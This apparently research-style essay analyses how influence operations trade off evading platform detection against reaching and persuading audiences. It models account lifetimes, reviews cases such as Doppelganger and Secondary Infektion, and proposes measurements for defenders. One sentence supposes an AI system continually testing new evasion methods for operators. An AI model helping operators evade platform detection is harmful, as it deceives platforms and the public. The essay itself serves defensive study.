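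Better evasion adds less influence once accounts last nearly as long as the campaign. In a 30-day campaign, cutting the daily removal rate from 20% to 10% raises an account's average time online by about 92%, but cutting it from 2% to 1% raises it by only about 15%, from 22.7 days to 26.0. Reaching the same people again also adds less than the formula implies, and in 2016 a small share of Twitter users accounted for most of the exposure to Russian posts.

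Takedowns of whole networks don't change the average total influence, but they make the total much less predictable. If a network has a 20% chance of removal each day, one in five networks is removed after one day, while about one in nine is still intact after ten days.

### Why older accounts are worth more

An operator who immediately replaces every lost account keeps the same number online. A lower removal rate then mainly saves work, because maintaining 100 accounts takes 20 new ones a day at a daily removal rate of 20%, and 10 at a rate of 10%. But replacements start without followers, so they usually reach fewer people than the accounts they replace.

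Suppose an account starts with 1,000 views a day and gains another 100 daily views for each day it survives. Its expected total is then

1,000/*h* + 100 × (1 − *h*)/*h*²

This comes to 7,000 views at a removal rate of 20% and 19,000 at 10%. Halving the removal rate now multiplies exposure by 2.7 instead of two. Even if hiding halves each day's reach, the account gets 9,500 views, 36% more than the original 7,000, whereas the operator in the table gained nothing from the same trade-off.

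The extra gain comes from the few accounts that last a long time. About 12% of accounts are still up after 20 days when the daily removal rate is 10%, compared with about 1% when it is 20%.

A larger audience may also make an account easier to catch, as the DartPost experiment suggested. If the removal rate rises as an account grows, the gain from followers will be smaller than in this example. A platform can demote an old account instead of removing it. Cutting its reach by 90% reduces exposure as much as cutting its lifetime by 90% would, and the operator may not notice the demotion.

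### What hiding has cost real operations

Doppelganger provides the best evidence that evasion can reduce an operation's audience. As Meta blocked the addresses of the operation's copied newspaper sites, the operators switched to redirect links with long or unrelated addresses. According to CyberScoop's *Russian influence op keeps trying but struggles to win hearts and minds*, these looked more obviously fake, and fewer people clicked on them. In April 2024 the operators stopped sharing either kind of link on Meta's platforms.

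Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) says that by the end of that year the operation had cut its posts down to images with a few words of text and no link. Meta calls these "memes to nowhere" and thinks the operators were trying to avoid automatic detection of links and keywords. The posts gave readers no article to read and no account worth following.

The operators gave up most of what might have persuaded anyone, but their accounts still didn't last longer, because Meta blocked most of their attempts before anyone saw them. Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, told reporters that forcing the operators to adapt "degrades the quality of the operation overall". Meta has an interest in saying so, and the published reports include no click rates, but the disappearance of the links is hard to explain otherwise. The loss was also limited to Meta's platforms, since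 the operation ran at higher volumes elsewhere.

The Iranian network that Meta removed late in 2025 lost quality too. In March 2026, Meta reported that the network's operators had soon tried to return, relying on speed and volume instead of elaborate fake personas. The new accounts did almost nothing except comment, and some stayed largely inactive, probably in reserve. A reserve account may survive for a long time, but it reaches almost no one until the operator uses it.

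The Russian operation Secondary Infektion went furthest in hiding itself, using most of its accounts only once. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, François and colleagues count at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms between 2014 and 2020. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, quotes their finding that very few of the stories had any impact, judged by outside users' engagement. The security company Recorded Future called the operation "stagnated" because its methods hardly changed. Its operators continued for six years with almost no response, so even clear evidence of failure may not lead people to change what they do.

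Other networks hid carefully and still gained followers. In August 2026 Meta described a network in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, whose Pages had about 184,200 followers. It adapted to Meta's limits on political advertising by advertising non-political patriotic material and introducing politics later, in ordinary posts. This helped it both evade enforcement and find an audience. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan had about 77,200 Instagram followers even though its operators hid their location, kept their brands separate and prepared reserve accounts.

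The difference may lie in what the operators hide. Operators can hide who runs an account, or from which country, without losing readers, because readers couldn't see that anyway. Hiding a message from a platform's filters tends to make it harder for people to find or understand as well. If so, the trade-off Goldstein describes between spreading widely and staying hidden applies mostly to hiding messages. One of his examples is an Iranian network whose accounts linked to websites that opened only in the Tor browser, which few people use.

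However, follower counts are weak evidence that these networks reached anybody. A network in Ghana that Meta removed in late 2024 had about 880,000 Instagram followers, but most were outside Ghana, the country it was trying to influence. Meta suspected that the operators had used fake engagement to look successful. The Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 had about 41,000 Instagram followers but negligible engagement from real communities.

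Meta often reports that it removed a network before the network could build an authentic audience. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) makes this claim about networks from Iran, China and Romania. If the networks would otherwise have grown, early removal prevented far more exposure than the accounts' short time online suggests. But some might never have found an audience, and the removals can't show which ones.

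### How long each gain lasts

A platform can defeat an evasion method on every account at once by updating its detector. It can also apply the update to old accounts, so an operator may lose months of accumulated followers in a day. After Meta first removed a network run from Benin in 2024, the network's operators changed tactics and hid their location better, but Meta kept finding and removing their accounts.

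People become wary one at a time, so a persuasive message may keep working longer. The operator can also reuse it on a new account or another platform after a takedown.

A small improvement in persuasion can therefore be worth more than a large one in evasion. Suppose an operator finds a way to double its accounts' lifetime, but the platform blocks it after four weeks. Ignoring followers, the operator gains about four weeks of its usual influence. A message that stays 10% more persuasive for a whole year gains it 5.2 weeks. To gain more through evasion, the operator would have to keep finding new methods, which is perhaps where an AI system that never stops testing would have the greatest advantage over people.

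The changes of mind may also be short-lived, as they largely were in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A persuasive method could work for years even if each change it produces fades within weeks. Before an election, an operator may only need to keep accounts up for the last few days, in which case it wouldn't matter if the evasion method failed a month later.

### Operations that need few accounts

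Some operations depend so little on fake accounts that the formula misses most of their influence. The influence of planted articles depends on how many there are, how long each stays online, how many people read it and how much it persuades them. Removing the accounts that promote an article leaves the article in place. The operator learns something about those accounts but little about how to get the next article published. Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation that pitched to editors, could have learned more about that from the editors' replies.

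This is an old method. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) covers the networks the company removed between 2017 and 2020. The company's announcement of the report describes operations that targeted local blogs and major newspapers and magazines as well as social media. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* compares two campaigns linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin that were exposed in October 2019 and December 2020. Both ran Facebook pages that posed as independent media. In the later campaign, one outlet also had people on the ground, branded merchandise and a daily podcast.

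Enforcement may encourage such methods. A platform representative told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by myparliament.ca, that tougher enforcement scatters networks across the internet and pushes them towards methods like those of Cold War espionage. The representative added that governments and police often have the best view of this activity. A front organisation with staff and an office is harder for a platform to detect than a fake account, but journalists can visit it, police can investigate it, and it is much harder to replace.

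One of two recent examples in Meta's August 2026 report is a Russian network that invented a research institute and placed papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites. Its Pages had only about 200 followers in total, as did its Instagram accounts, so losing them may have mattered little.

The other example involves ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, and a Russian public relations firm. Their network placed favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president, on American news sites that publish for payment. At the same time, it surveyed Americans on whether they viewed him positively. This is unusually direct evidence of an operator trying to measure opinion, though Meta mentions no comparison group.

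### Measuring evasion and persuasion separately

A defender who sees that an operation has become more influential still needs to know which factor has risen. Carnegie Endowment's *The Online Operations Kill Chain* (2023) offers a model for comparing operations stage by stage, and Meta uses this model to organise its evidence. As Meta describes the stages, operators establish a presence, disguise it, engage with potential audiences and respond to takedowns. Comparing these stages can show where an operation changed its methods, but defenders need other evidence to measure whether it persuaded anyone.

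The number of accounts a platform removes is a poor measure of evasion because it can also rise when people open more fake accounts. Meta (2026) acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of fake accounts as a share of daily active people rose from about 4% to 5%. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Meta said that, of the fake accounts it disabled, it had identified over 99% before any user reported them, but that figure excludes the accounts it never found.

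*Account lifetime* is more useful, but the average age at removal can mislead. If a platform catches 90 of an operation's 100 accounts after one day and misses the other ten, the average age at removal is one day. If a better detector then finds those ten after 200 days, the average rises to 20.9 days, which looks like better evasion even though detection improved.

To avoid this mistake, the platform should group accounts by the month they opened and compare the groups after the same length of time, such as a year. It could also open its own test accounts, run them the same way each month and record how long they survive. The first method would still miss accounts that nobody ever finds, but the second would not.

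*Reach per account* should count views by real people in the intended audience, since followers can be fake or live in the wrong country. Lawfare suggests engagement and website traffic as indicators of an operation's reach but acknowledges that reach can be hard to measure. Platforms have much better data on views than outsiders do. Meta's reports usually give follower counts and advertising spending, so adding views per account would make them much more informative.

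*Cost of replacement* shows what it costs an operator to keep accounts up longer. Keeping 1,000 accounts up at a daily removal rate of 20% takes 200 replacements a day, or $200 if each costs $1. If the operator can halve the removal rate only by using accounts that cost $3, it needs 100 replacements a day, but the daily bill rises to $300. A well-funded client may accept the extra cost. In 2024 Meta called Doppelganger a "smash-and-grab" effort that spent heavily despite losing accounts every day.

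Advertising costs per follower also vary widely. Among the networks in Meta's August 2026 report, one aimed at Hungary spent about 9 cents and the invented research institute about $16. These figures are only a rough guide, because advertisements can reach people who never follow the account.

None of these measurements shows whether the posts have become more persuasive. To test that, researchers could show posts from removed networks to randomly chosen volunteers, then tell the volunteers where the posts came from. Meta already shares such material with vetted researchers through its Influence Operations Research Archive.

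| Measurement | If only evasion improves | If only persuasion improves |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of accounts opened in the same month | Rises | Stays the same |
| Real views per account per day | Falls if hiding costs reach, or rises if older accounts gain followers | Stays about the same |
| Cost of replacing lost accounts | Falls, unless better-hidden accounts cost more | Stays the same |
| Opinion change per exposure in an experiment | Stays about the same | Rises |

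Researchers would need to repeat the experiment every year and retest some of the old posts each time. If the old posts become less persuasive, the audience has probably grown warier or lost interest in the subject. If new posts are more persuasive than old ones on the same subject tested in the same year, the operators have probably improved their messages. Small improvements would be hard to detect without a very large study.
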